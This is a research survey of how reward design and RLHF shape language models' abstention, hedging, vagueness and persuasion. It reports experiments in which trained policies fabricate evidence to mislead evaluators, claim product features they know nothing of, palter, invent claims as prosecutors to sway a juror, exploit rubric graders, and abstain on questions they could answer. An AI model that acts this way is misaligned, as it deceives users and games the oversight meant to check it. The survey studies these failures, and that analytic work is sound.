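### Whether models learn the threshold

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tried simply telling models the penalty for a wrong answer. They gave 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions in mathematics, medicine and science, allowed them to abstain, and stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1 percent of questions and got more than 10 percent wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues, however, did increase abstention with a system prompt that described when a model shouldn't answer.

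Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into the reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model for each value of λ. The table shows how three of these copies did on hard competition mathematics. The last two columns give the average reward per question if a wrong answer loses 1 or 10 points.

| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Reward if an error costs 1 | Reward if an error costs 10 |
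|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Each of these three models was the best of the three under the penalty it was trained with, so the models did learn to trade coverage against errors. On logic puzzles, where the researchers could control the difficulty, models trained with λ between 1 and 5 abstained on 5 to 10 percent of easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of hard ones. Training a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt worked less well. On mathematics, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies.

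The puzzle model trained with λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle and earned 0. The copy trained with λ = 10 would have earned 0.56 per puzzle under the λ = 20 penalty, because it was right more than 99 percent of the time when it answered.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer a likely reason for such collapses. Their training algorithm compares several attempts at a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model is right with probability p on that question, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" when λ is below p/(1 − p), which is Chow's rule rearranged. But an update on one question also changes how the model behaves on others. If abstaining scores higher on most questions, the model can learn to abstain even on questions it could have answered.

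Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted the outcome of a whole training run from the model's average accuracy. On school mathematics, their small Qwen model was initially right on 70 percent of the questions it answered, so the formula predicted that it would stop answering if the penalty exceeded 2.3. Two runs with a penalty near 9 ended with the model refusing nearly everything, but one with a penalty near 2.9 kept answering. They explain that training also makes the attempts more accurate, so a model can keep answering despite a penalty above the predicted limit if it improves before it stops trying. They demonstrated this with a control experiment on logic problems but ran no such control for abstention, where these few runs are the only evidence.

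In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) report results that fit the same account. They fixed the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know". If that reward is s, the model should answer when p, its chance of being correct, is above (1 + s)/2. IBM's Granite model initially answered 47 percent of medical exam questions correctly, and a Qwen model answered 68 percent.

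| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions jumped from 7 to 78 percent once the required confidence passed its average accuracy. Qwen, whose accuracy was above the required confidence in every row, kept answering most questions. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough, but Granite's jump is too large to be chance.

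Reinforcement learning can also fail in the opposite direction. Before training, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" on open-ended mathematics problems, so the algorithm had hardly any abstentions to reinforce, and the model never learned to abstain. Jha and colleagues first had to train it on examples with 30 percent of the answers replaced by "I don't know". This cut its wrong answers from 54 to 26 percent, but it also cut its correct answers from 46 to 35 percent.

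### Reinforcement learning and unanswerable questions

The three-way reward covers questions the system might get wrong. When no correct answer exists, a developer can label the question unanswerable. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unsolvable one, and 0 for anything else.

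Four small models trained only on solvable problems refused at most 2 percent of unsolvable ones. Song and colleagues call this loss of refusals the hallucination tax. Replacing 10 percent of the training problems with unsolvable ones raised the refusal rate to between 73 and 90 percent for three of the models. The fourth, a smaller model specialised in mathematics, reached only 1 percent. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. It fell by up to 10 points on one competition, but that test had only 40 problems.

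This reward teaches a different skill from the three-way reward, because it trains a model to detect defective questions without training it to recognise its own limits. If u is the chance that a problem is unsolvable, and q is the chance of answering it correctly if it is solvable, "I don't know" earns u on average and an answer earns (1 − u) · q. When the model is certain that a problem is solvable, u is 0, so even a wild guess is at least as good as "I don't know".

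Some of the labels are also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's changes and found that about 13 percent had not made the problem properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded a refusal to solve a problem that was still solvable.

AbstentionBench tests a wider range of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24 percent less, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from, although both had become better at solving problems. Larger models abstained about as often as smaller ones, and letting one reasoning model think for longer improved its accuracy but not its abstention.

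The benchmark also helps show which stage of training reduces abstention, because the developers of Tülu 3 released copies of the model from each stage. Abstention generally improved during training on example conversations and then on human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It fell in the final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers. Reward models' bias against "I'm not sure, but" therefore doesn't necessarily make preference training reduce abstention, perhaps because annotators also prefer a reply that corrects a false premise to one that accepts it.

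AbstentionBench covers models from 2024 and early 2025, but studies from 2026 found similar patterns. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models tended to abstain less well than their non-reasoning versions, and that their reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention. In a test of robot planning, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. Across six models, abstention averaged 41 percent when the object in an instruction was missing and 3 percent when the instruction could refer to several objects.

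### When there is no answer key

All these rewards depend on someone knowing which answers are right or which questions have none. Even a good answer key contains errors, and these limit how large the penalty can be. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49 percent of questions on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. If each error caused the key to reject a correct answer, a system that could answer every question correctly would still have only a 93.5 percent chance of getting full marks on each one. With the penalty λ above about 14, it would do best to abstain on every question.

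"I don't know" is the wrong answer to reward when a question has a false premise. Anyone who knows that Mauritania is a republic knows why the question has no answer. Song and colleagues' reward checks for the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box, so a correct explanation there would get no reward. The answer key for such questions has to contain the correction, and the grader has to recognise it in many wordings. *Abstain-R1* (2026) partly addresses this by training a model to add a clarification after it refuses.

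Open questions are even harder to score. A developer could label P versus NP as unanswerable and reward abstention, but a bare "I don't know" would then score as high as an accurate account of what mathematicians have ruled out, as it would under AbstentionBench's yes-or-no marks. A developer can score a forecast's stated probability once the outcome is known, but that may take years. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks score correct, wrong and abstained responses separately, and leaves the scoring of partial answers in longer replies as an unsolved problem.

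A reward model could fill the gap because it can score any reply without an answer key. But it would be scoring the kind of wording that Fein and colleagues found a bias against, on questions where nobody can measure that bias by checking the answers.

### Too much abstention

A system that always says "I don't know" would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of unanswerable questions. AbstentionBench guards against this by including answerable questions, and the models tested on it seldom abstained on those. Song and colleagues' evidence is weaker because all their answerable test questions were mathematical. After training on unsolvable mathematics, two of their models refused 94 and 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, such as one about where all aliens are located, but the models may have learned to refuse factual questions in general.

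The three-way reward also gives "I don't know" the same score whether or not the system could have answered. Mohamadi and colleagues' results suggest how many answerable questions this can hide. They took the puzzle model trained with λ = 1, a setting that makes answering worthwhile when the chance of being correct is above 50 percent. Whenever the model abstained, they asked it again, up to 64 times in all. Abstentions fell from 19.5 to 0.5 percent and correct answers rose from 77.5 to 92.5 percent, so roughly four in five of the abstentions that were replaced became correct answers. The comparison favors the model, because it could abstain until an attempt went well, but many of its abstentions were on puzzles it could solve.

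A developer could penalise a system for declining to answer a question it usually gets right in other attempts. This requires an answer key, and the right penalty depends on who handles the question next. If a chatbot unnecessarily declines to calculate a dog's dose and a vet takes over, the user loses a few minutes, but a user with nobody else to ask may have to guess.

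## Persuasive text that settles nothing

A policy that loses reward for writing "I don't know" can also avoid errors by writing something too general to be wrong. Suppose a user asks why the Roman Empire fell in the west, a question on which historians still disagree. A policy could give any of these replies:

| Reply | Wording | What a critic could object to |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "The Vandals' capture of Carthage in 439 was the decisive blow, because the western government lost its richest provinces and could no longer pay its armies." | The date, the lost revenue and the word "decisive" |
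| Hedged | "I'm not sure any single cause was decisive, but the Vandals' capture of Carthage in 439 probably did the most damage, because it cost the western government its richest provinces." | The same facts, plus the stated doubt |
| Vague | "A complex interplay of political, economic, military and social factors gradually weakened Rome, and each reinforced the others." | Almost nothing |

The hedged reply is probably the most useful, because it gives a cause and makes clear that the cause's importance is disputed. The vague reply is true, but it would be about as true of most other fallen empires.

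RLHF could still teach a policy to write the vague reply. The argument has four premises:

1. People often can't check an answer, so they judge it by surface signs such as confidence, length and breadth.
2. A reward model trained on their choices learns to reward those signs.
3. Training against that reward model makes the signs more common in the policy's replies.
4. The policy ends up writing text that convinces people without settling their question.

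Researchers have found evidence for each premise, but mostly in separate experiments and on questions with correct answers.

### What people go by when they can't check

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers look for ten types of error in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group rate the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Workers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, as we would expect if facts take more effort to check.

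The researchers then used hidden instructions to make language models write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the texts themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the difference was larger for assertive texts. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The crowdworkers seem to have treated a cautious tone as a sign of mistakes.

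Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This doesn't establish that people rewarded assertiveness itself, because good answers may also sound more assertive. The cautious texts may have been worse in other ways, since the models had instructions to write as if unfamiliar with the topic. The evidence about missed errors is stronger because it comes from comparing the crowdworkers' judgments with a separate check of the same texts.

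*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said what they wanted from a chatbot and then rated its replies. About 60 percent of the conversations analysed were about values or controversial topics. Among replies to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal wording were at least as strongly associated with ratings as automatic measures of the qualities people had said they wanted, such as factuality.

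But those automatic measures may have missed much of what people noticed. People who prioritized a quality tended to prefer replies from language models that other participants rated highly on it. Surface preferences can also be reasonable. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. Surface signs clearly affect people's judgments, especially of accuracy, but people don't judge by them alone.

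### Reward models that prefer vagueness more than people do

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour vagueness, defined as covering many aspects superficially instead of giving concrete information that addresses the question. If a user asks about the benefits of exercise, for example, a specific reply might explain that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while a vague one might say that it helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The paper also tested length, list formatting, jargon and excessive agreement with the user.

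To isolate each trait, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add the trait, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. For vagueness, they asked GPT-4o to keep the two versions roughly the same length. For each trait, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs.

On average, four reward models scored the vague version higher about 61 percent of the time, much more often than the human judges preferred it. The models' rankings differed from the human majority's in more than half of the vagueness pairs, so random choices would have matched people at least as well. Across all five traits, the average rate of disagreement was 39.4 percent.

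These results complicate the first premise, because if vague text persuaded people and the reward models simply copied them, the two should have agreed. However, the three human judges of vagueness were the paper's authors, because the questions concerned research on language processing and often required expert knowledge. Crowdworkers judged only the other four traits. On vagueness, the study therefore compares reward models with people who could recognise a substantial answer and knew what the experiment was about. Ordinary annotators might have liked the vague versions more.

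It isn't clear why the reward models favor vague responses. In a sample of their training data, annotators chose the response formatted as a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one response was a list. Their preference for jargon was weaker, at 54.4 percent. But the correlation between vagueness and human choices was about the same in the training data as in the new pairs, so the reward models probably didn't learn this from a strong human preference for vagueness. They may have learned to reward another feature that vague responses often have. In the paper's longest example, the vague reply covers eight labelled topics, so a reward model could have responded to its breadth or its list-like layout.

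Some other evidence suggests a preference for specificity instead. *BiasScope* (2026), a study of how to detect biases in LLM judges, lists a "specificity bias" towards detailed information even when general information is more relevant. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that larger language models assigned more probability to wrong specific completions than to correct generic ones, while smaller models did the reverse. That study measured the probability of text under language models, not the scores a reward model would give it. The two sets of findings could also be compatible, because a reply that touches on eight topics may look thorough, while a single generic statement looks uninformative. If so, the reward models favour breadth more than vagueness.

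### Training against vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias with extra training examples. They took pairs in which neither response was vague, made the rejected response vague, and trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen response. They did the same for the other traits. The reward models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and their scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

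Conflict fell most for vagueness, by about 23 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: 9 to 36). The reduction is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Conflict rose by about four points for excessive agreement and five for list formatting, though both changes were within the margin of error.

The researchers tested the corrected reward models on fixed pairs of responses and did not train a policy against them. The omission matters because removing one bias can make a policy exploit another, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a length penalty.

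The policy's stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels without the penalty. Adding the penalty shortened its replies but made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the problem.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without another taking its place. A penalty for vagueness could also replace one problem with another. The policy might start inventing names, dates and figures, since those make a reply specific whether or not they are true.

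### Why vagueness can beat a hedge

Reward models tend to mark down hedged answers but favour vague ones, which commit to even less. Readers can see from a hedge where an answer is weak, but they have nothing to fault in a vague claim. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may have penalised vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false.

A simple model shows how both preferences can hold at once. Suppose a reward model gives s points for a specific claim and v points for a vague one, and subtracts h points for a hedge and k points for an error that people would notice. Let w be the probability that a specific claim is wrong, and d the probability that people notice if it is. To be generous to the hedge, suppose that it excuses any error. The average scores are then

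specific claim: s − w · d · k

hedged claim: s − h

vague claim: v

Suppose s is 2, v is 1, h is 1.5 and k is 5. The hedged claim scores 0.5, which is always less than the vague claim's score of 1. The specific claim scores higher than the vague one only when w · d is below 0.2. If half of the policy's specific claims are wrong, it earns more by being specific only if people notice fewer than 40 percent of its errors.

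With these numbers, better fact-checking would move a poorly informed policy from false details to vague claims, and the policy would never learn to hedge. If the penalty for a hedge were reduced to 0.5, the hedged claim would score 1.5 and always beat the vague one, and the plain specific claim would be best only when w · d is below 0.1.

These values are invented, and real reward models don't add up points for each claim, but this simplified model helps explain why the evidence about vagueness is mixed. An expert who recognises a good specific claim gives it many more points than a vague one, while someone who can't tell them apart may give both the same. The model also shows that a developer who wants policies to express doubt has to compare the scores of hedges with those of vague claims as well as confident ones.

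### Satisfying the customer without answering

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how training for immediate satisfaction affects a policy. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The researchers reused the shopping chatbots from their *RLHS* study that had been trained on judgments made right after each conversation.

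The researchers focused on the cheapest of three products and one feature that the customer required. They told the chatbot that this product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information about the feature. They then had a language model classify what the chatbot told the customer. The table shows how often a Llama 3 chatbot claimed that the product had the feature.

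| Information given to the chatbot | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the chatbot had no information, the share of replies that correctly left the matter uncertain fell from 62.3 to 9.7 percent. An older Llama 2 chatbot changed similarly.

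One chatbot's reply shows how persuasive text can replace an answer. A customer who required an OLED display asked whether three televisions had one, but the chatbot had no information about the panel type of two of them. Before RLHF, it told the customer this and offered to look at other products. After RLHF, it said these two could deliver "superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which are advantages of OLED, but didn't say whether they had OLED displays.

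To test whether the chatbots still had the right information, the researchers asked them directly whether each product had the feature. They took the probability of a "yes" as the chatbot's belief and compared it with what the chatbot had told the customer:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

Suppose a chatbot assigns probabilities of 90, 80, 20 and 10 percent to four products having a feature. If it tells customers that only the first two have it, the correlation between its beliefs and its claims is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it also says the third product has it, the index rises to 0.35. A chatbot that always stated the opposite of its belief would have a correlation close to −1 and an index near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs.

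After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbots still had accurate information about the products but had become less likely to report it. They acknowledge that the probability of a one-word answer may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The index also requires a claim that can be coded as yes or no, so it can't measure how vague the reply about Rome is.

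For less clear-cut cases, the researchers had a language model look for four kinds of misleading text: empty rhetoric, which sounds persuasive but has no substance; weasel words, which are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement; paltering, which uses true statements to mislead; and unverified claims, which are made without evidence. All four became more common after RLHF.

People often disagree about what belongs in these categories. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each combination of reply and category. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words, where 0 means chance agreement. The language model matched the majority view 70 to 90 percent of the time, but a majority is an unreliable standard when individuals disagree this much. In a second study, 89 to 96 percent of individual judgments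 agreed with the model, though participants had seen its reasoning first, which probably influenced them.

The claims about product features are stronger evidence because the researchers knew what information the chatbot had. But the chatbots were trained with language models standing in for people, so the experiment doesn't establish that human annotators would have given the same rewards. It does show what a policy can learn from a reward for immediate satisfaction.

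The vague kinds of text, empty rhetoric and weasel words, also weren't associated with a significant drop in the buyer's benefit in the shop after RLHF. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.89, and unverified claims with a drop of 0.53. This difference makes sense for purchases, where a false impression about a feature leads directly to a bad choice. For the question about Rome, the harm would be that the user learns almost nothing, which a measure of purchases can't detect.

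### Wrong answers that convince people

An earlier study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested the last premise by measuring whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. In one task, the policy chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long passage, then argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision. In a second task, programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

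The researchers trained policies with three different rewards. The table shows how often evaluators accepted answers when the policy was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | False approvals before RLHF | False approvals after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model trained on chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
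| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the policies' accuracy. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after training, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained policies wrote more consistent arguments with subtler mistakes, and their fabricated evidence was more convincing. One reply contained invented quotations with economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

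Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training setup. On the passage questions, the reward models saw the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage. When they checked these shortened passages with GPT-4o, about 86 to 88 percent didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models lacked the text needed to check its answers.

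The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer policy that wrote out its reasoning, and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer policy but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Access to the passages accounts for most of the improvement, but the decline in the original setup also depended on other details. The critics did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would find the newer policy's remaining errors more convincing after training.

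In a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team said they had deliberately left out the passage to simulate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also pointed out that shortened inputs are common in widely used training software. This setup is reasonable to study, but it makes the result narrower than their paper's title suggests. The experiment shows that wrong answers can become more convincing when the policy doesn't have enough information to answer correctly and the reward model doesn't have enough to detect the errors.

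### When persuasion is the goal

Wei, Desai and colleagues trained policies directly on persuasion (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, October 2026). The policies acted as prosecutors in cases based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey, and another language model acted as a juror. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue. Its reward was mainly the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting, whether or not its arguments were true.

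A small Qwen model raised a sceptical juror's probability, which started at 10 percent, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Against sceptical jurors, the policies went from inventing about one claim per case to inventing more than six. They also used more coercive language, such as urging the juror to "update your belief". These habits carried over to conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which the policies had not been trained on.

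Some honest methods, including logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in the juror's view, so persuasion didn't require dishonesty. But the reward didn't depend on whether the methods were honest. The policies also got worse at recognising claims they had made up when asked about them, so not every false claim was deliberate deception.

The most successful remedy combined instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples to imitate, and penalties for misleading methods. Training the policy to detect fabrications did not reliably help by itself. The experiment used an artificial juror and rewarded only persuasion, so the increases are not estimates of what ordinary RLHF would do. The policies learned to invent details more than to be vague, as we would expect when false details are convincing and the reward doesn't penalise them.

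### When there is no correct answer to restore

These experiments depended on facts that somebody could look up, such as which option a passage supported, whether a television had an OLED display, and whether a prosecutor's claim was in the evidence. If the question were why Rome fell, researchers could check when the Vandals captured Carthage, but they couldn't calculate a rate of false approvals for the conclusion that this was the decisive cause.

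The incentive to persuade carries over to open-ended prompts. Chandna and colleagues could correct the training setup by restoring the missing passages, which made answering correctly a practical way to earn reward. No missing passage would settle the question about Rome, or whether it is better to be feared or loved. The critics reasonably treat missing information as a flaw in a reading test, but it is normal for these prompts. A reward model can still assess the facts and reasoning in a reply.

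The measured increases in deception don't apply in the same way to questions on which informed people disagree. Persuading someone of a conclusion isn't a fault there, and a good argument for or against the death penalty should be persuasive. A policy could win approval on such a question by inventing a supporting fact, writing something vague, or giving an honest argument that people find convincing. The existing experiments don't show how often ordinary training would lead to each.

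The closest evidence comes from political prompts in *Machine Bullshit*. On these prompts, the chatbot's use of weasel words rose by about 10 percentage points after RLHF, and its use of empty rhetoric rose by about 6. But the instructions for detecting weasel words included "might" and "could" as examples, so the detector could have counted an honest hedge as evasive. A reply could have avoided that label by stating a disputed political claim as fact.

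## Whether a reward model can tell a resolved answer from a partial one

An honest "might" and an evasive one can look identical on the page. The difference is whether the reply settles as much of the question as the evidence allows. To score replies on that basis, a reward model would have to do four things:

1. Recognise the kind of prompt. "It depends on your position" may help a manager who asks whether to be feared or loved, but not a student who asks what Machiavelli thought.
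2. Know what would settle it, such as a usable rule, an answer to each reading or a correct account of why nobody knows.
3. Check that the response does this and doesn't just mention the right topics.
4. Score partial insight, which narrows a question without settling it, between resolution and evasion.

A single score is enough to distinguish a resolved answer from a partial one, because a reward model takes the prompt as well as the response as input, and a set of scores can represent any ranking. Learning the right ranking from comparisons is difficult, because they record which reply someone preferred but not whether it resolved the question. Partial credit is especially hard to learn this way. Suppose 95 percent of people prefer a resolving reply to a partial one, and 95 percent prefer the partial reply to an evasive one. The Bradley–Terry model then scores the partial reply exactly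 halfway between the other two, even if it is nearly useless.

### Whether scores follow the prompt

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models adjust their rankings to what a prompt asks for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in style, such as in formality, length and technicality. They then wrote four prompts, each of which made a different response the right one. In a task about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

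A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time, so it would pick the right one 25 percent of the time and win half of the pairwise comparisons. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27 percent of the time and won 69.97 percent of the comparisons. Reward models do use the prompt, but the best model's rate of picking the right response is only about a third of the way from 25 percent to 100 percent.

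Some of the errors may come from the benchmark itself, since people inspected only a fifth of the tasks. The test also concerns style, and its prompts make the desired style fairly clear, whereas a prompt's wording often doesn't reveal whether it has an answer. "Who is the king of Mauritania?" is worded like "Who is the king of Jordan?", but only Jordan has a king.

Developers can reduce the problem by sorting prompts by type before scoring the answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that checked answers to closed problems directly and scored answers to open questions against lists of criteria. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. For unanswerable questions, *Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs* (2025) proposes training a reward model to favour one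 fixed abstention. A fixed sentence, like a bare "I don't know", can't explain what is wrong with each question.

### Checking an answer that nobody knows

A reward model may be able to reject a bad answer without knowing the right one. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. It first tested language models on an exam with known answers, and found that as the models got stronger, their ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to produce them.

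Nie and colleagues built checkers for the unsolved questions that look for factual and logical errors, judge each answer repeatedly and combine the verdicts. The best model's answers passed on 15 percent of the questions, and human reviewers confirmed that some of those answers were correct. The researchers designed the checkers to rule out false answers, not to prove an answer right, so people still have to review the answers that pass.

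This approach favors vague replies, which contain little that a checker could rule out. It also doesn't apply to contested prompts, because Nie and colleagues kept only questions with an objective answer.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric lists criteria for judging replies to a prompt, which makes the standard explicit so that people can inspect and correct it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used rubrics to train a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions.

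A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, based on a reference answer, and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, GPT-4o-mini read each response and marked every criterion as met or not met. A formula then combined the marks:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls had a weight of 0.9. Each described an error, and a response earned the points by not making it. The researchers also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which gave the best results overall.

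The best version of rubric-based training improved scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a judge's marks without a rubric. HealthBench grades medical conversations against rubrics written by doctors, so part of the larger gain may come from getting better at satisfying rubrics.

Open questions rarely have a reference answer, but another of the paper's experiments shows that rubrics can help without one, though less than rubrics based on a reference. A policy trained with neither a rubric nor a reference scored 23.9 percent on HealthBench. Giving the judge only a reference raised the score to 31.7 percent, and giving it only a rubric written without a reference raised it to 32.0 percent. A rubric based on a reference raised it to 35.9 percent.

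For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, and other experts reviewed the criteria. To check that the rubrics didn't favour one conclusion, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55. A sample this small could miss a difference of up to about 0.1, but the result suggests that a rubric can score a verdict on a contested question by its reasoning.

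### A rubric for the fall of Rome

Here are three replies to the question of why the Roman Empire fell in the west:

- Resolving: "Lost tax revenue probably mattered most. When the Vandals took Carthage in 439, the west lost its richest provinces and could no longer pay its armies. The east faced invasions too, but it kept Egypt's taxes. Historians who blame civil war would reply that Roman infighting let the Vandals in."
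- Partial: "The Vandals took Carthage in 439, and the west lost its richest provinces, which made it harder to pay its armies."
- Evasive: "A complex interplay of political, economic, military and social factors gradually weakened Rome, and historians still debate their importance."

With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, a careful grader might mark them like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Resolving | Partial | Evasive |
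|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific cause and explains how it weakened the western state | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Argues which cause mattered most, or explains what that judgment depends on | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests the explanation against a rival or a comparison | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledges that historians disagree | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Avoids factual errors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
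| Score | | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The scores rank the replies correctly, but the evasive reply earns three-quarters of its points for saying nothing false. Deducting points for errors, instead of awarding points for avoiding them, would lower the evasive reply's score to 0.10 and the partial reply's to 0.33.

A careless grader might accept "economic" and "military" factors as a specific cause. The evasive reply would then score 0.56, higher than the partial one. It would still score higher if points were deducted for errors, by 0.43 to 0.33.

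Extra criteria can cause a partial answer to outscore a resolved one, even with a careful grader. Suppose the rubric's author adds ten optional criteria, each met by mentioning one possible cause. A reply that mentions all ten, explains one, notes that historians disagree and makes no errors would score 0.75 without judging which cause mattered most. The resolving reply mentions three of the ten and would score 0.70.

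Zhu and Lazar (2026) make a related objection to MoReBench in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, arguing that a good moral analysis organises the relevant considerations but doesn't have to list every one. They asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model covered 81 percent of the content of the human rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 percent. When the same models answered the dilemmas, Llama scored 54 percent and Claude scored 71 percent. Even a small model can evidently name most of the considerations, so naming them is weak evidence that a reply has resolved the dilemma.

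The wording of the criteria also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 percent of the human rubrics broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting them to comply raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

### How policies exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that careless grading and lopsided criteria both caused problems during training. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong language model as the grader. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied.

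With the weak grader, the share of this new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. In about a third of the rejected cases, the criterion had two parts and the response met only one. In about a fifth, the response addressed the general topic but didn't make the specific claim. Such mistakes give partial answers full marks. The strong grader made far fewer of them, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

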